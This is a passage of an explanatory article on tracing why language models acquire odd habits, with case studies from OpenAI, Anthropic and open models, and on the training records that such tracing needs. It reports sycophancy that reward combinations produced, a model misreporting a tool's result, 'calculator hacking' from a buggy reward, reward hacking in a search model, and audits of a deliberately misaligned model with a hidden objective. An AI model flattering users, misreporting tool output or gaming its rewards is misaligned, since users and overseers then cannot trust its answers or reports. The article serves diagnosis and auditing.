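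| Main and both new rewards | 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.05 |

With either new reward alone, training still favours candour. With both, it favours flattery, and there is no single faulty reward to find.

Separating the effects of three changes would take eight training runs, one for every combination, and more to allow for differences between random seeds. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no such comparison. It tests changes separately before combining them, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. If it kept the separately trained versions, it could have measured sycophancy in each one afterwards without new training.

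Sycophancy also can't be detected by counting a telltale word, and the OLMo 3 experiments showed that the data that causes it may contain no examples of it. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

### Russian answers to English messages

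Early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that helped find out why. It uses two models that start as copies of Claude. The first turns the activations at one token into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. The descriptions sometimes include invented details, so the researchers look for themes that recur across several tokens and check them by other means.

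In one case, a user wrote in English about sitting up at 3 a.m. drinking vodka, and the model replied in Russian. The descriptions had mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. It seemed to have treated the user as a Russian speaker writing in a second language. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated into English but the responses had not. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, they suspected such data before confirming that it existed, which makes a coincidence less likely.

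The explanation makes sense, because traces of foreign phrasing in a translated prompt would help a model predict the language of the response. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not describe retraining the model without the faulty pairs, so their evidence is of the same kind as OpenAI's evidence about goblins.

According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, which reports the model's safety tests, earlier Claude 4 models sometimes referred to instructions from "Jones Foods", a fictional company in a published experiment on AI safety. Anthropic believes the models learned this from transcripts released with the experiment, many of which were in their training data. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally did the same, but the final version did so much more rarely, although Anthropic had made no change aimed at the habit. Even when a habit disappears after a fix, therefore, something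 else may have caused the change.

Anthropic also examined why Opus 4.6 told a user that a tool had returned 491, the correct answer to a calculation, when the tool had returned 492. An attribution graph suggested that the model did not mean to mislead. It had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and this result outweighed the tool's. The researchers had wondered about intent because features associated with deception were active, but those features became active only after the model had written its answer. This explains how the model produced the wrong report, but not which training made it prefer its own result to the tool's.

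### Bugs and badly designed rewards

Sometimes the cause is an error in the training program. GPT-5.1 had a habit of using its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something, which OpenAI staff called calculator hacking. A forum comment by Jayjader quotes what appears to be OpenAI's explanation, that a bug in training had rewarded superficial use of web tools. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues later found that an automated audit of GPT-5.1's answers to real conversations from the previous model's users would have revealed the habit before release. GPT-5.4 still did this in about 35 of every 100,000 turns.

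*What Broke & Why* (2026) attributes one training collapse to a badly designed reward in code that worked as intended. A model learning to answer questions by searching for sources could earn points for searching, for citations that looked well grounded and for the right format, whether or not its answer was correct. By step 1,000, its training score was about 0.50, while the share of exactly correct answers on separate test questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The engineers doubled the maximum response length, and the collapse recurred. This is good evidence that the length limit was not the main cause, but it does not prove that the reward was responsible. A run with a different reward would be a better test.

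### Retraining to check the cause

A suspected cause is easier to check when the training data are public. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, studied odd habits in Tülu 3, whose developers released all of its data. The model sometimes answered ordinary questions with code when the questions contained formal words. To find out why, the researchers had a language model write ten short descriptions of every prompt and ten of every response in the fine-tuning data. They took the 1,000 response descriptions closest to "provides extensive code examples" and counted which kinds of prompt went with them. Prompts with elaborate, formal vocabulary went with 831 of the 1,000. The word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses came from a single coding dataset.

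A count like this only shows that two things occur together. To study another odd behaviour, Murray and colleagues also changed the data and trained new models. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 wrongly replied that he had not. Its fine-tuning data included about 250 questions of the same form, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, where the premise was false and the correct response was to reject it.

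The habit weakened when the researchers removed some of these questions, and also when they added similar questions about true inventions. The new models still rejected over 90% of false premises. The rest of the dataset containing these questions, about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to push back against users, also contributed to the habit. Without it, the models were less inclined to contradict people in general. These experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how much of the habit would remain after reinforcement learning.

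Xiao and Aranguri also retrained their model to test what caused its harmful compliance, a fault they had found without looking for it. They compared the change in the model's activations on ordinary user prompts with the direction of each training pair, then grouped similar prompts and pairs. One group showed that the model had learned to put section titles in bold. Another matched the harmful compliance with the training pairs that encouraged it. A person still had to read the groups and notice which mattered.

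### Auditing a planted objective

In all these cases, nobody knew the cause beforehand. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model that its developers had deliberately misaligned, so that others could investigate it and check their conclusions against the known cause.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this model to automated auditors, which are language models that investigate on their own. Auditors that could read descriptions of the model's activations found the root cause more often than auditors with other tools. Some succeeded without access to the data that had caused the misalignment. Earlier automated auditors had needed those data. The researchers had not trained the description tool on them either.

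Auditors can therefore sometimes find out what is wrong with a model without its training data. But these auditors still needed the model's activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders. A planted fault may also be easier to find than an accidental one. Xiao and Aranguri cite research showing that narrow fine-tuning, a common way to plant a fault, leaves strong traces in a model's activations, so they chose to study a fault from a real training process.

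### Which records does tracing need?

OpenAI could compare responses with and without goblins because it had the text of the responses and the score from each reward. If it had kept only the total score, the Nerdy reward would have been much harder to single out. Nautiyal's training logs lacked the text of the responses, so he had to generate new ones. A record of each example's source would show which parts of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data came from models that already had the habit.

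The table gives rough sizes for a seven-billion-parameter model trained on 10 million responses of 2,000 tokens each, scored by ten rewards. It assumes four bytes per stored number or token.

| Record | Use in an investigation | Approximate size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seeds and order of the data | Repeating the run, or finding what came just before a change | 40 MB |
| Writer of each response | Removing or replacing one writer's data | 40 MB |
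| Score from each reward | Finding the reward that favours a habit | 400 MB |
| Text of the responses | Comparing responses with and without the habit | 80 GB |
| One checkpoint | Restarting training with a single change | 84 GB |

The checkpoint is large because a faithful restart with AdamW needs three numbers per parameter: the weight and two running averages. At an assumed price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing 100 such checkpoints would cost about $170 a month, or about $24,000 for a model with a trillion parameters. The other records together would cost less than $2. Even with all these records, an engineer may need the same hardware and software to repeat a run exactly, as the Breakout experiments showed.

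Searching the records is also cheap compared with training. Xiao and Aranguri put the cost of ranking all their preference pairs at $30 with their own method, $320 with gradients and $500 with a language model as judge. But to confirm a cause, they had to repeat the whole preference-training stage for every change to the data, so they tested only one behaviour thoroughly.

Confirming a suspected cause can take even more computation in reinforcement learning. According to *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026), problems often appear only after long training, and small inconsistencies in numerical precision or in the copying of weights between machines can cause them. Restarting from a checkpoint saved shortly before the problem appeared avoids much of the work, if the cause had not already taken effect by then.

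### What outsiders can see

People outside OpenAI saw the goblins and, later, the attempt to suppress them. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that, in the published instructions for its Codex program, OpenAI twice told GPT-5.5 not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons and other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Readers could infer that the model had a habit of mentioning them, but could not connect it to the Nerdy reward until OpenAI explained it. They had even less information about the sycophantic update, since OpenAI admits that it did not say enough in its release notes about what had changed.

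Outsiders can estimate how common a known fault is. Williams and colleagues estimated the rates of faults in OpenAI's models from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. These estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for estimates from the company's own recent conversations. Neither set of conversations contains the rewards or training examples needed to find a cause. Xiao and Aranguri needed both the training data and intermediate checkpoints, and they say that the OLMo models are the only recent, competitive open models released with both.
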